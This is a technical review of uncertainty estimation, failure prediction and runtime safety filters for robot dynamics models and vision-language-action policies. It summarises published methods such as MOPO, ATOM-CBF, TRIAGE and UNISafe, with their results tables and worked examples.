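A robot's mistakes affect what it observes next, whereas in the perception tests a network's answer to one image had no effect on the next. Errors also compound when a planner uses a dynamics model to predict several steps ahead, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. If every step adds an error of 1 cm and enlarges the existing error by 10%, the prediction is off by about 16 cm after ten steps.

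Control also has the advantage that a dynamics model's prediction can be checked against the next observation, whereas a pedestrian detector may never receive the correct label. But a planner has to choose its action before that observation arrives, so it needs an uncertainty estimate in advance, which usually comes from the disagreement between ensemble members.

In dynamics models, that disagreement often rises on unfamiliar inputs, but it can stay level or fall when the physics changes. In robot policies, uncertainty scores usually predict failure better than chance, but they are much better at identifying tasks that the training data covers poorly than at predicting which attempts at a task will fail.

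### Uncertainty penalties and the edge of reach

Offline model-based reinforcement learning trains a policy on imagined runs, using a dynamics model learned from a fixed dataset. The policy tends to exploit places where the model is wrongly optimistic. MOPO, a method that Yu and colleagues published in 2020, discourages this by subtracting a penalty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

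Here $u$ is the dynamics model's estimated uncertainty about the result of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. MOReL, from the same year, instead ends an imagined run with a penalty once it leaves the region the model covers. Both methods assume that training goes wrong because of errors in the dynamics model.

Sims and colleagues (2024) found in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that training could fail even with an error-free dynamics model. To limit compounding errors, offline model-based methods simulate only a few steps from each recorded state. Some states can then be reached only at the last step of a simulated run, so the learner never tries actions from them. It still uses their estimated value (the total future reward it expects from them) to judge the actions that lead there.

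Suppose an action in recorded state A leads to state B, which is absent from the dataset, and imagined runs last one step. The learner sets the action's value to its immediate reward plus 0.9 times the estimated value of B. If the value network estimates B's value as 100 when it is actually 0, the learner overestimates the action's value by 90. Nothing corrects this error, because no imagined run continues from B. An ensemble of perfect dynamics models would all predict B, so the penalty for disagreement would be zero. The dynamics ensemble doesn't measure the learner's uncertainty about future reward.

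### A case where disagreement tracked distance

A tokamak confines hot plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. If the plasma becomes vertically unstable, it drifts towards the wall, and the controller needs to know how fast the instability is growing. In *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reproduce the output of a physics code that takes about three minutes per case. The network takes about 35 milliseconds on one processor core. It predicts a growth rate instead of the next state, so its errors don't compound as they do when a dynamics model is repeatedly fed its own predictions.

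The training data combined measurements from Alcator C-Mod, an experimental tokamak, with simulated scenarios for a newer machine, SPARC. The spread of a five-member ensemble had a rank correlation of 0.73 with an input's Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training data. Errors were also larger where the spread was larger, averaging 3.1 per second in the quarter of test cases with the least spread and 18.3 in the quarter with the most. Part of this relation may arise because growth rates ranged from 5 to 1,200 per second, and larger values leave room for both larger errors and larger spread.

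Kumar and colleagues also trained networks on C-Mod data alone and tested them on SPARC. The average error was 18.7 per second, up from 8.1 for networks trained on both machines, and the average spread was 24.3, up from 7.6. An alarm set at twice the usual spread flagged 67% of the SPARC cases, compared with 12% after joint training. The researchers had picked SPARC cases whose overall plasma parameters overlapped with C-Mod's, so the extra spread probably reflects other differences between the machines, such as the layout of walls and coils. A distance based only on the overall plasma parameters could miss these differences.

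Conditions were favourable, because the same physics code supplied every label and the differences between the machines were visible in the network's inputs. The ensemble was still overconfident on the most extreme SPARC cases, where its 90% intervals contained the code's answer only 81.4% of the time, compared with 89.2% on C-Mod.

### Disagreement over imagined runs

Robots that work from camera images often use a world model, a dynamics model that predicts learned image features. On four simulated tasks, *Biased Dreams* tested the kind of recurrent world model used in the Dreamer family of learning agents. When 50-step imagined runs started from unfamiliar states, disagreement among the five members of an ensemble was high at first but soon fell to the level seen in runs from familiar states, while the error in predicted body positions kept growing.

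The researchers attribute this to the model's tendency to drift back towards familiar states. Suppose a robot stays at position 8, far from training data centred on 0, but the model halves the predicted position at every step. After three steps the prediction is 1 and the error is 7. If the ensemble's disagreement is a tenth of the predicted position's distance from 0, it has fallen from 0.8 to 0.1. The low disagreement correctly indicates that predictions near 1 are easy, but the robot is still at 8.

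The unfamiliar starting states had the highest disagreement, so some of the fall in disagreement would have happened anyway, as extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That can't explain the runs from familiar states, where errors also grew and disagreement stayed low. The world model also overestimated rewards during imagined runs, perhaps because it drifted towards familiar states where the trained policy had done well. In an ensemble that predicted joint angles and speeds directly, an unfamiliar run instead became unstable and its uncertainty grew, which is safer for a planner.

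Disagreement can also become a poor predictor of error within a single family of models when the actions change. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the disagreement among five predictors had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error in predicting future image features when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027 when the actions were random.

### Changed physics in a world model with frozen features

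In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested whether disagreement changes when the physics does. They used DINO-WM, a world model that converts camera images to features with a frozen pretrained network, meaning its weights stay fixed. A second network predicts the next frame's features from the last three frames and the actions. The task was Push-T, in which a simulated round pusher moves a T-shaped block. The predictor receives the pusher's position and velocity as numbers but must infer everything about the block from the images.

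Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors on different random samples of recorded runs and used the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty estimate. They trained another network to convert features into block positions so they could measure errors in pixels (the block is 120 pixels across). For each condition they ran 200 pairs of simulations that were identical until something changed partway through one of them. The predictors predicted one step ahead from three real frames, which could show the change.

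The table shows each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged run. "Surprise" is the difference between the features predicted for a frame and its actual features.

| Change | Block position error | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, so the block keeps sliding | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block raised from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
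| Block shoved by 80 pixels, at the moment of the shove | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |
| Sluggish arm | No response | No response | No response |
| New lighting, same physics | No physical effect | – | 1.13 |

Changing the lighting raised disagreement the most, although it was the only change that did not affect the physics. On the slippery floor, errors nearly tripled while disagreement fell by about a quarter. At a threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of unchanged runs, disagreement flagged only 2% of the slippery-floor runs.

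The value of 1.00 for the shove is uninformative because the shove hadn't yet appeared in the predictors' inputs. Two steps later, when the displaced block was fully visible, disagreement was 0.74 times its usual value and the alarm flagged 3% of runs.

Disagreement responded weakly to unusual action sequences. Khan and Šiljak tested these in imagined runs from a single starting frame, so the result isn't directly comparable with the table. By step 10, the position error was 2.6 times as large as with ordinary actions, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. By step 50, disagreement was lower than with ordinary actions.

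Disagreement mostly followed how far the block moved in a step (rank correlation 0.57). This makes the slippery floor more puzzling, because the block moved nearly twice as far there and disagreement should have risen. When Khan and Šiljak grouped steps by how far the block had moved, disagreement on the slippery floor was 0.55 to 0.86 times its usual value in every group.

Disagreement was somewhat useful under familiar conditions. For predictions one step ahead, it had a rank correlation of 0.56 with position error and identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. In imagined runs, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15, so disagreement no longer ranked the errors well. It did keep growing over 50 steps, so these predictors didn't show the drift back to familiar states that *Biased Dreams* describes.

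### Why the members agree on an outdated rule

The frozen features did contain evidence of the slippery floor. A small classifier given the same three frames could tell whether the floor had become slippery with an AUROC of 0.77. Khan and Šiljak therefore tested whether the predictors used that evidence by replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removes all information about the block's motion. On the slippery floor, this changed the one-step error by less than 3%, both for their three predictors and for the fully trained model released by DINO-WM's developers. Substituting frames from a different run raised the error by 6% to 65%. The predictors used the content of earlier frames but made almost no use of the block's motion between them.

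Little in their training required them to learn about it. On the ordinary floor the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the action nearly determine the next frame. All the training runs also used the same friction. Each predictor could fit the data by learning that the block stops when the pusher leaves it, and on the slippery floor all three made the same mistake. As with the worn motor in the one-slope robot model, the spread can't reveal a change in a rule that no member represents.

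Khan and Šiljak classify the slippery floor as concept shift and argue that ensemble spread responds only to unfamiliar inputs. But their own classifier's AUROC of 0.77 means that the inputs changed too. A block that slides with nothing touching it is unfamiliar. The ensemble missed this partly visible change as well as the change in dynamics that caused it.

A more diverse ensemble might fix part of the problem. The three predictors shared an encoder, an architecture and a source of data, so they were likely to extrapolate similarly. Khan and Šiljak suggest that different encoders or random priors could produce more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs. But they argue that even a diverse ensemble can't disagree about the block's motion if no member uses that motion to make its predictions. They didn't test this, and an ensemble varied enough to include some members that track the motion might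 well disagree on a slippery floor. They expect training on a range of frictions to solve this case, but that training still wouldn't require the predictors to learn about anything else that stayed constant.

The study covers one task and one world model, and its three predictors had about 5% as much training as the released model. It measured positions through a second network, which typically added 4.8 pixels of error, while the block error being measured was typically 7.9 pixels. Correcting for this raised the slippery-floor effect from 2.79 to 3.04 times the usual error. The main uncertainty is therefore how far the finding extends to other world models.

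Surprise rose under the slippery floor, the friction change and the shove. It flagged 85% of runs with the shove at the same 5% false alarm rate. A planner can't use surprise to compare actions the robot hasn't taken, but surprise reveals a changed rule one step after the change takes effect.

### Uncertainty in robot policies

A policy outputs only actions, so it makes no prediction to compare with the next observation. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a short sequence of movements. Some generate this sequence by flow matching, which starts from random noise and refines it in steps. Different noise can lead to different but equally good movements, so the variation between samples is largely aleatoric.

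One way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to train a second policy. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) runs one policy's refinement steps and compares each adjustment with the one the other policy would make at that step. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) uses only one policy and computes a score from the refinement process itself. The score adds no overhead and identified failing runs well before they ended.

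Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make four copies of a single trained policy, each with small random changes to its weights. They give the original and the copies the same starting noise and use the variance of the five policies' actions as the uncertainty score. The idea is that training data constrain the policy's behaviour in familiar situations, so slightly altered copies should agree there.

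The evaluation used 6,000 simulated runs in 12 suites that moved objects, changed the surroundings or altered the objects' appearance. The method's average AUROC for separating failed runs from successful ones was 0.866, against 0.814 for the variance between action samples, and it beat sampling in all 12 suites. This is reasonable evidence that varying the weights gives information about failures beyond what varying the noise provides.

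Weight perturbation's advantage over the entropy of the sampled actions is much less certain. Entropy averaged 0.843 and did better in six of the 12 suites. Most of the gap comes from one suite with moved objects, where entropy scored 0.428 and weight perturbation 0.640. Without that suite, entropy would average 0.880 and weight perturbation 0.886. Lee and Har also used each run's highest score at any time. Failed runs tend to last longer and so have more chances to reach a high score, which may somewhat inflate all the AUROCs.

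The method needs no extra training, but someone has to choose the strength of the weight changes. Lee and Har used a strength of 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on a real robot arm. In a preliminary test on the arm, a strength of 0.3 gave an AUROC of only 0.400. They chose both values by checking how well the score detected failures under familiar conditions, so the method still needs some failed runs.

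### Does novelty or uncertainty predict failure better?

A robot can succeed in a situation it has never seen. In one of Lee and Har's suites, the policy completed 93.6% of its runs with altered objects. A novelty detector detected failures in those runs with an AUROC of 0.630, compared with 0.958 for weight perturbation.

The detector uses random network distillation, in which a second network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed, randomly weighted network on familiar inputs. The second network should do this badly on unfamiliar inputs, so the gap between the two outputs serves as the novelty score. The score measures only how unfamiliar an input is, so it can be high even when the policy can handle that input.

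*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, by Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), presents FIPER, a system that combines this kind of novelty score with the entropy of sampled actions. They prefer entropy to variance because a good policy may have several distinct options. Suppose half the sampled actions pass an obstacle 1 metre to the left and half pass it 1 metre to the right. If the samples are instead scattered evenly between those positions, many of them hit the obstacle, yet the variance falls from 1 to 0.33. The entropy, calculated by dividing the range into eight equal bins, rises from 1 bit to 3 bits.

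FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short window and predicts failure only if both totals exceed their thresholds. It needs successful runs to set the thresholds but no failed ones. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated and two real tasks, with changes such as different block sizes and a rotated rope.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

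| Test | Novelty | Action entropy | Third method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Har, 12 simulated suites | 0.630 | 0.706 | 0.760 (weight perturbation) |
| Lee and Har, real robot | 0.908 | 0.725 | 0.825 (weight perturbation) |
| Römer and colleagues, five tasks | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 (novelty and entropy together) |

Uncertainty in the actions predicted failure better than novelty did in the two broader tests, but novelty was clearly better on the real robot. The robot test had one task, a fixed camera and one change, from a green cup to a black one. Lee and Har suggest that novelty corresponds more closely to failure in such a restricted setting. The test also had only 50 runs, 20 of which failed, so it is weak evidence for preferring novelty in general.

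Requiring both signals mainly reduced false alarms. With thresholds that varied during a run, FIPER flagged 91% of failures and raised no alarm in 65% of successful runs. Alerting on either signal caught every failure, but only 5% of successful runs had no alarm. Compared with entropy alone, requiring both signals raised balanced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.96 when a robot pushed a chair and from 0.82 to 0.85 when one folded a rope, but made almost no difference in the three simulated tasks.

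#### Signals inside the policy

A policy's internal activations may hold information about failure that its actions don't show. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, with a black rectangle covering part of the camera image. This cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed runs, the classifier ranked those steps above earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.496 for the variance of the actions under small changes to the image.

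Action variance may still have detected the shift. Every frame in these runs had the rectangle, so a perfect shift detector would give them all the same score and get an AUROC of 0.5. The comparison also favours the classifier, which was trained on labelled failures and tested on the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as in training. The classifier might have learned to recognise a late stage of the task.

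The classifier's AUROC fell to 0.689 when Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it. In a separate check on unaltered images, it averaged 3.32 warnings per run. None of the 100 runs with a colour change failed, so any alarm about the change would have been false. This is odd, since 43 of the 100 runs with unaltered images failed.

### Unfamiliar tasks and unlucky attempts

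*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße et al., 2026) separates detecting shift from predicting failure. It compares the disagreement between two policies with a less compute-intensive score, which applies the Gaussian process variance formula to the internal features of a single policy. This score measures how far a starting situation is from those in the training demonstrations.

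Disagreement between two policies and scores from a single policy can both detect an unfamiliar input. When the instructions were strongly paraphrased, the disagreement separated the new wording from the old with an AUROC of 0.95, and the best single-policy score reached 1.00. The task stayed the same, so a good policy could ignore this shift.

Keller and colleagues then compared average uncertainty on each of ten household tasks with how often the policy failed at that task. The rank correlation was 0.75 for disagreement and 0.77 for one of the single-policy scores. Counting the training demonstrations for each task gave 0.82. At the first of the two stages they tested, the policy had no demonstrations for seven of the ten tasks and almost always failed them, so any score that was higher on those seven would correlate well with failure. Disagreement did reveal a shift here, but checking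 the list of training tasks would have revealed it too.

Predicting which attempts at the same task would fail was much harder. After ten rounds of extra demonstrations, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.55 within tasks, and the best single-policy score reached 0.61. This was partly because 44% of the variation in success at that stage came from differences between repeated runs from the same starting position, which no score computed from the first observation could predict.

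## How can a controller use both signals while it is running?

A controller can use an uncertainty score before it acts, to choose a safer action or keep a larger safety margin. It can use a shift signal, such as the gap between predicted and observed motion, to judge whether a learned component still works and how to respond. In simulation, methods of both kinds prevented many failures. These methods work only if the signal rises in the conditions that cause the errors. Needless responses can also stop a robot from finishing its task.

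### Choosing a response

A controller can continue, slow down, improve its observation, switch to a fallback or ask a person for help. The best choice depends on how likely a failure is and the loss each response causes. Suppose a delivery robot has a probability $p$ of a collision if it continues, and a collision causes a loss of 1,000 units. Slowing down causes a loss of 0.1 and halves the probability, while stopping causes a loss of 1 and removes the risk. The expected loss is $1000p$ for continuing, $0.1 + 500p$ for slowing down and 1 for stopping. The robot should therefore continue if $p$ is below 0.02%, stop if it is above 0.18%, and slow down in between.

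*Defensive Perception* (Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, 2023) proposes similar stages for driving. As the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout passes successive thresholds, the car issues a notification, slows down and finally moves to a safe state. Engineers would need data on how often failures follow each dropout score, because the score isn't a probability of collision. Vogt and colleagues average the score over all the pixels in a frame, which can hide high uncertainty about a small object. If a pedestrian fills 1% of the image and the uncertainty there rises from zero to its maximum of 1, the average rises by only 0.01.

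The response also has to suit the cause. Clearing a misted lens improves a car's view but doesn't shorten its braking distance on ice. Hodge and colleagues describe an update strategy that specifies the system's immediate response to an alert and how its engineers should then fix the problem.

### A safety margin that grows with uncertainty

Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, make a robot more cautious around obstacles when its perception is more uncertain. Their method builds on control barrier functions, which describe safety with a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state $x$. The state is safe when $h(x) \ge 0$. The controller may only take actions that satisfy

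$$\dot h(x) \ge -\kappa\big(h(x)\big)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\kappa$ is an increasing function with $\kappa(0)=0$. The closer the robot gets to the edge of the safe region, the more slowly it may approach. If it starts in a safe state and always satisfies the condition, it stays safe. This guarantee assumes that the controller knows the true state and has a correct model of how the robot moves.

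Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall. Then $h = d - 1$, where $d$ is its distance from the wall in metres, and choosing $\kappa(h) = 0.5h$ limits its approach speed to $0.5(d-1)$ metres per second. It may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 3 metres away, and must stop approaching at 1 metre. A safety filter leaves the planned action alone if it meets this limit, and otherwise changes it as little as needed to meet the limit.

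Perception error undermines the guarantee because the filter has only an estimate of the distance, $\hat d$. If a network estimates 3 metres when the true distance is 2.2, the filter allows 1 metre per second instead of 0.6. Subtracting a margin $\epsilon$ from the estimate changes the limit to

$$v \le 0.5(\hat d - \epsilon - 1)$$

and a margin of 0.8 metres restores the correct speed. Earlier methods used an error bound worked out in advance, which an unfamiliar image can exceed. ATOM-CBF calculates the margin from an uncertainty score:

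1. Take measurements from familiar conditions for which the true state is known, and compute the perception network's error and uncertainty score for each.
2. Discard measurements whose scores are unusually high or low.
3. Divide each remaining error by its score and keep the largest ratio.
4. While the robot is running, multiply this ratio by the score of each new measurement to get the margin.

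With a ratio of 2 metres per unit of uncertainty, a score of 0.05 gives a margin of 0.1 metres and a score of 0.4 gives 0.8 metres. But if the network overestimates the distance by 0.8 metres while the score stays at 0.05, the robot will stop at an estimated distance of 1.1 metres, when it is only 0.3 metres from the wall.

Discarding unusual scores prevents a few measurements from making the ratio of error to score very large. For example, an error of 0.05 metres with a score of 0.001 would give a ratio of 50, and a later score of 0.4 would then produce a margin of 20 metres.

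#### Results on a car and a walking robot

Yun and Azizan tested ATOM-CBF on a simulated F1Tenth, a small racing car that locates obstacles with a laser scanner. They trained its perception network on circles up to half a metre in radius, then tested it on squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 metres. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs per method with the unfamiliar shapes. SCOD is the score that compares a new input's gradient with those of the training data.

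| Safety filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with a deep ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The ensemble detected shift better, with an AUROC of 0.997 against 0.956 for SCOD, but it was much worse for control. Its scores were often at least ten times as high on unfamiliar shapes as on familiar ones, which made the margins so wide that the car couldn't find a way past. SCOD's scores rose by a factor of about 2.5. When scores are used to set a margin, the size of the increase matters as well as whether unfamiliar shapes score higher than familiar ones.

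The results also depended on which calibration measurements Yun and Azizan kept. They first discarded measurements with scores more than one standard deviation from the mean, which left about 85% of them. When they widened this limit to five standard deviations, the ratio for distance more than doubled, and the share of runs in which the car reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%.

The margins often failed to cover the true errors. With SCOD, the intervals contained the obstacle's true distance only 20.6% of the time and its true direction 54.4% of the time. The absence of collisions therefore doesn't show that the method bounded the error. Some errors are harmless, such as placing an obstacle closer than it is, and a modest margin may be enough to make the car turn away early. The filter also knew the obstacle's true radius, which a real car would have to estimate.

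In another simulation, researchers trained a four-legged robot to interpret camera images of clear scenes with a sphere, then tested it in fog with a cube as the obstacle. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs with an ordinary barrier function and in none with ATOM-CBF, using either uncertainty score. The robot had no goal to reach, and the underlying controller steered it towards the obstacle, so the test measured safety but not whether the robot could still do useful work.

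#### Does the ratio carry over?

ATOM-CBF assumes that the ratio of error to uncertainty in familiar conditions also holds in new ones. Its calibration resembles conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set an interval that contains the truth at a chosen rate. Yun and Azizan point out that conformal prediction loses its guarantee when new data come from a different distribution. They use the largest ratio from familiar conditions as a cautious substitute, and say that safety still depends on the score detecting unfamiliar inputs.

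A controller can instead allow for some shift in advance. The filter in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) simulates possible runs using disturbances from the familiar distribution, then checks whether those runs are safe using a stricter threshold, which is meant to cover other distributions close to the familiar one. This approach doesn't rely on a score to detect the shift, but someone has to decide how large a shift to allow for, and the robot acts more cautiously even when nothing has changed.

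### Separate responses to bad readings and changed dynamics

In *TRIAGE*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) use two signals to choose between correcting a robot's observations and weakening its actions. They tested the method on a simulated arm that lifts a cube, without retraining the arm's policy.

One signal is the Mahalanobis distance between the current observation and familiar ones. Observations include joint positions and the cube's position. If the distance is greater than it is for 95% of familiar observations, the controller averages five new readings. Averaging five independent readings reduces a noise standard deviation of 0.05 to about 0.022.

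The other signal is the prediction error of a dynamics ensemble. Five networks predict how the observation will change after an action, and the controller compares their average prediction with the change it observes. If the error is too large, the controller weakens the next action by 30%. Noisy readings could also cause large errors, so Kumar and colleagues trained the networks on inputs with added noise, paired with the noise-free changes.

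Prediction error, like the "surprise" measured in *Nothing to Disagree About*, can reveal changed physics even when all five networks make the same wrong prediction, but only after the robot has acted.

#### What the signals measure

TRIAGE calls the Mahalanobis distance "aleatoric" and the prediction error "epistemic", but other researchers use Mahalanobis distance to detect out-of-distribution inputs. If someone put the cube in an unfamiliar place, the distance could rise even with perfect sensors, and averaging more readings would only confirm where the cube was. Prediction error mixes the model's mistakes with randomness in the outcome. A wheel that slips unpredictably on a familiar floor would raise the error even if the model had learned the correct probabilities.

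The labels do suit the two disturbances in the experiment, which were random sensor noise and a change in the cube's mass or friction. The table shows how often the arm lifted the cube in 1,000 runs per condition. In the changed dynamics condition, the cube has twice its original mass. The "combined signal" method applies both responses whenever either signal passes its threshold.

| Method | No disturbance | Sensor noise | Changed dynamics | Both |
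|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided policy | 100.0% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 44.6% |
| Always correct observations | 97.4% | 89.2% | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Always weaken actions | 88.6% | 58.4% | 78.3% | 50.2% |
| Combined signal | 96.8% | 80.6% | 70.1% | 59.4% |
| TRIAGE | 99.6% | 94.2% | 84.2% | 80.4% |

With both disturbances, TRIAGE succeeded in 80.4% of runs, compared with 59.4% for the combined signal and 44.6% for the unaided policy. The observation signal exceeded its threshold on 84.6% of time steps and the dynamics signal on 13.8%. The combined method would therefore have weakened the arm's actions on most steps, although the changed mass mattered mainly while the arm was grasping and holding the cube.

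The wrong response can be worse than none. When only the mass was changed, the policy performed slightly worse with the combined signal than it did unaided. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to errors that resampling introduced into readings that were already accurate.

The results probably overstate what observation recovery could achieve on a real robot. TRIAGE draws its five new readings around the true state of the arm and cube, which the simulator records without noise. A real robot would have to use repeated measurements or a method such as a Kalman filter, which combines new readings with predictions from earlier ones. Neither would remove a calibration error that affects every reading in the same way.

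Kumar and colleagues also report a correlation of only 0.048 between the two signals, but they measured it on videos of pedestrians. The better evidence for the robot is how often each signal passed its threshold. Under sensor noise, the observation signal passed its threshold on 85.2% of steps and the dynamics signal on 1.8%. With the heavier cube, the observation signal passed on 6.1% of steps and the dynamics signal on 12.4%.

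Weaker actions helped with the heavier cube, but they aren't always safer. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If a controller weakens the braking by 30%, the car needs more than 14 metres. Reducing speed would be safer here than weakening every command.

### Comparing plans before acting

Robust imitative planning, an early method, uses an ensemble to compare whole driving plans (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020, *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*). Each member of the ensemble learns to estimate how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given plan. The planner can choose the plan with the best average score or the one with the best worst-case score.

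Suppose three ensemble members assign one plan log-likelihoods of −1, −1 and −8, and all assign another plan −4. The first plan has the better average (−3.3 against −4), but the second has the better worst case (−4 against −8). The variance between members, which the method uses to detect shift, is about 11 for the first plan and zero for the second. Choosing by the worst case avoids a plan that one member scores as very unlikely, but it can't help if every member gives the same dangerous plan the highest likelihood.

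Filos and colleagues trained the planners in a simulated town and tested them on types of road that the town didn't have. The table shows the share of journeys completed without an infraction.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Ensemble, best average | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Ensemble, best worst case | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

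The ensemble helped on all three kinds of road, but it still failed on most journeys with roundabouts. Choosing cautiously among plans isn't enough if none of them is good. Filos and colleagues therefore added a version that asks an expert to take over when the variance exceeds a threshold, which works only if the expert can respond in time. They measured uncertainty four seconds before each crash, and a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 60 metres in that time.

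#### Avoiding uncertain states several steps ahead

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, extend this idea to world models. Their filter, UNISafe, treats a highly uncertain prediction as a possible failure and looks for actions that keep the robot away from it. For a predicted state $z$ reached with uncertainty $u$, the safety margin is

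$$m(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\; c(\tau - u)\}$$

where $\ell(z)$ is negative for failures that the model has learned to recognise, $\tau$ is the highest acceptable uncertainty, and $c$ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the model predicts a known failure or is too uncertain about what will happen.

The filter then estimates the lowest margin the robot will encounter if it chooses its future actions as safely as possible. Suppose $\tau$ is 1, and pushing a block to the left has an uncertainty of 0.6, but every action after that has an uncertainty of at least 1.5. Checking only the next step would allow the push, but UNISafe would reject it and take a fallback action that keeps the robot in familiar states.

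UNISafe measures uncertainty about each transition between states, because a model can predict a familiar state after an unfamiliar action. In one example, a world model was trained without any data of a car entering a dangerous area. When the model simulated the car driving there, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A detector that checked only the predicted state would not have flagged this.

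In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

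Adding epistemic uncertainty cut failures by ten percentage points, but most of the prevented failures became unfinished attempts rather than successes. The filter replaced about 38% of the policy's actions. Using total uncertainty prevented slightly more failures, but the arm ran out of time much more often because the filter also avoided outcomes that were merely random. This is good evidence for separating the two kinds of uncertainty when a robot has to finish its task.

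Seo and colleagues set $\tau$ by conformal calibration on familiar runs, which limits how often the filter flags familiar conditions as unfamiliar. This calibration doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect any particular share of dangerous conditions. In a simpler test with a simulated car, raising the calibrated threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states the filter identified from 95% to 43%. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and encounters no unknown disturbances or visual distractions.

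### Keeping a fallback available

Switching to a fallback can create a new danger. For example, a drone that lands whenever its vision fails may come down on a busy road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) therefore requires the controller to keep a safe fallback ready throughout normal operation.

At every step, the controller plans a normal route and a fallback route that begin with the same action. The fallback must lead to a "recovery set", a group of states where the robot can remain safe without its learned perception. For the drone, this might be the ground on either side of the road. Before crossing, the drone slows down until it has a fallback that reaches the far side. If a monitor then raises an alarm, the controller follows the fallback it already planned.

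Sinha and colleagues calibrate the alarm on runs in which perception failed. Let $N$ be the number of such runs, $\delta$ the chosen risk tolerance, and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ the total variation distance between the faults seen in calibration and those met in use. Then

$$\Pr(\text{missed fault}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{N+1} + d_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

With a tolerance of 5% and 49 faulty runs, the chance of missing a fault is at most 7% if the conditions stay the same. If the faults differ by a distance of 0.2, the bound rises to 27%.

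Unlike ATOM-CBF, this method doesn't need the score to track the size of the error. A poor score makes the calibrated alarm go off more often when perception is working, but the limit on missed faults still holds. But the engineer has to collect examples of perception failing in the conditions where the robot will work.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to follow a runway. They trained its vision network on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. At a risk tolerance of 5%, after calibration on 100 runs, the aircraft almost never stopped when there was no perception fault. In a test at a 10% tolerance, it never left the runway, and over 80% of the runs in which it stopped would otherwise have failed.

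Braking to a stop is a simple fallback, but more complicated tasks may need a way to recover and continue. *RoboMonitor* (2026) tracks a robot's progress and starts a predefined recovery when a step fails. On a real robot packing reels, it detected 15 of 18 failures and recovered from 13. The robot completed 35 of 40 trials, and the monitor never started an unnecessary recovery. Monitoring progress keeps the robot from reacting to harmless changes, but it works only for failures that leave time to recover.

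*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes another monitor of this kind, Sentinel, which checks whether a policy's successive actions are consistent and uses a vision-language model to judge the robot's progress. It detected over 97% of previously unseen failures in simulated and real tasks. The two checks complement each other. For example, a robot that stands still may produce consistent actions, but the progress check can catch the failure.

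### Assumptions, false alarms and missed shifts

The methods differ in what they need to be true, and each can miss shifts that break its assumptions.

| Method | Main assumption | Cost of a false alarm | A shift it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM-CBF | Error stays in proportion to uncertainty | A detour, or a robot that gets stuck | Images that cause large errors but low scores |
| TRIAGE | Unusual readings come from sensor noise | Worse readings or weaker actions | A small, constant sensor error |
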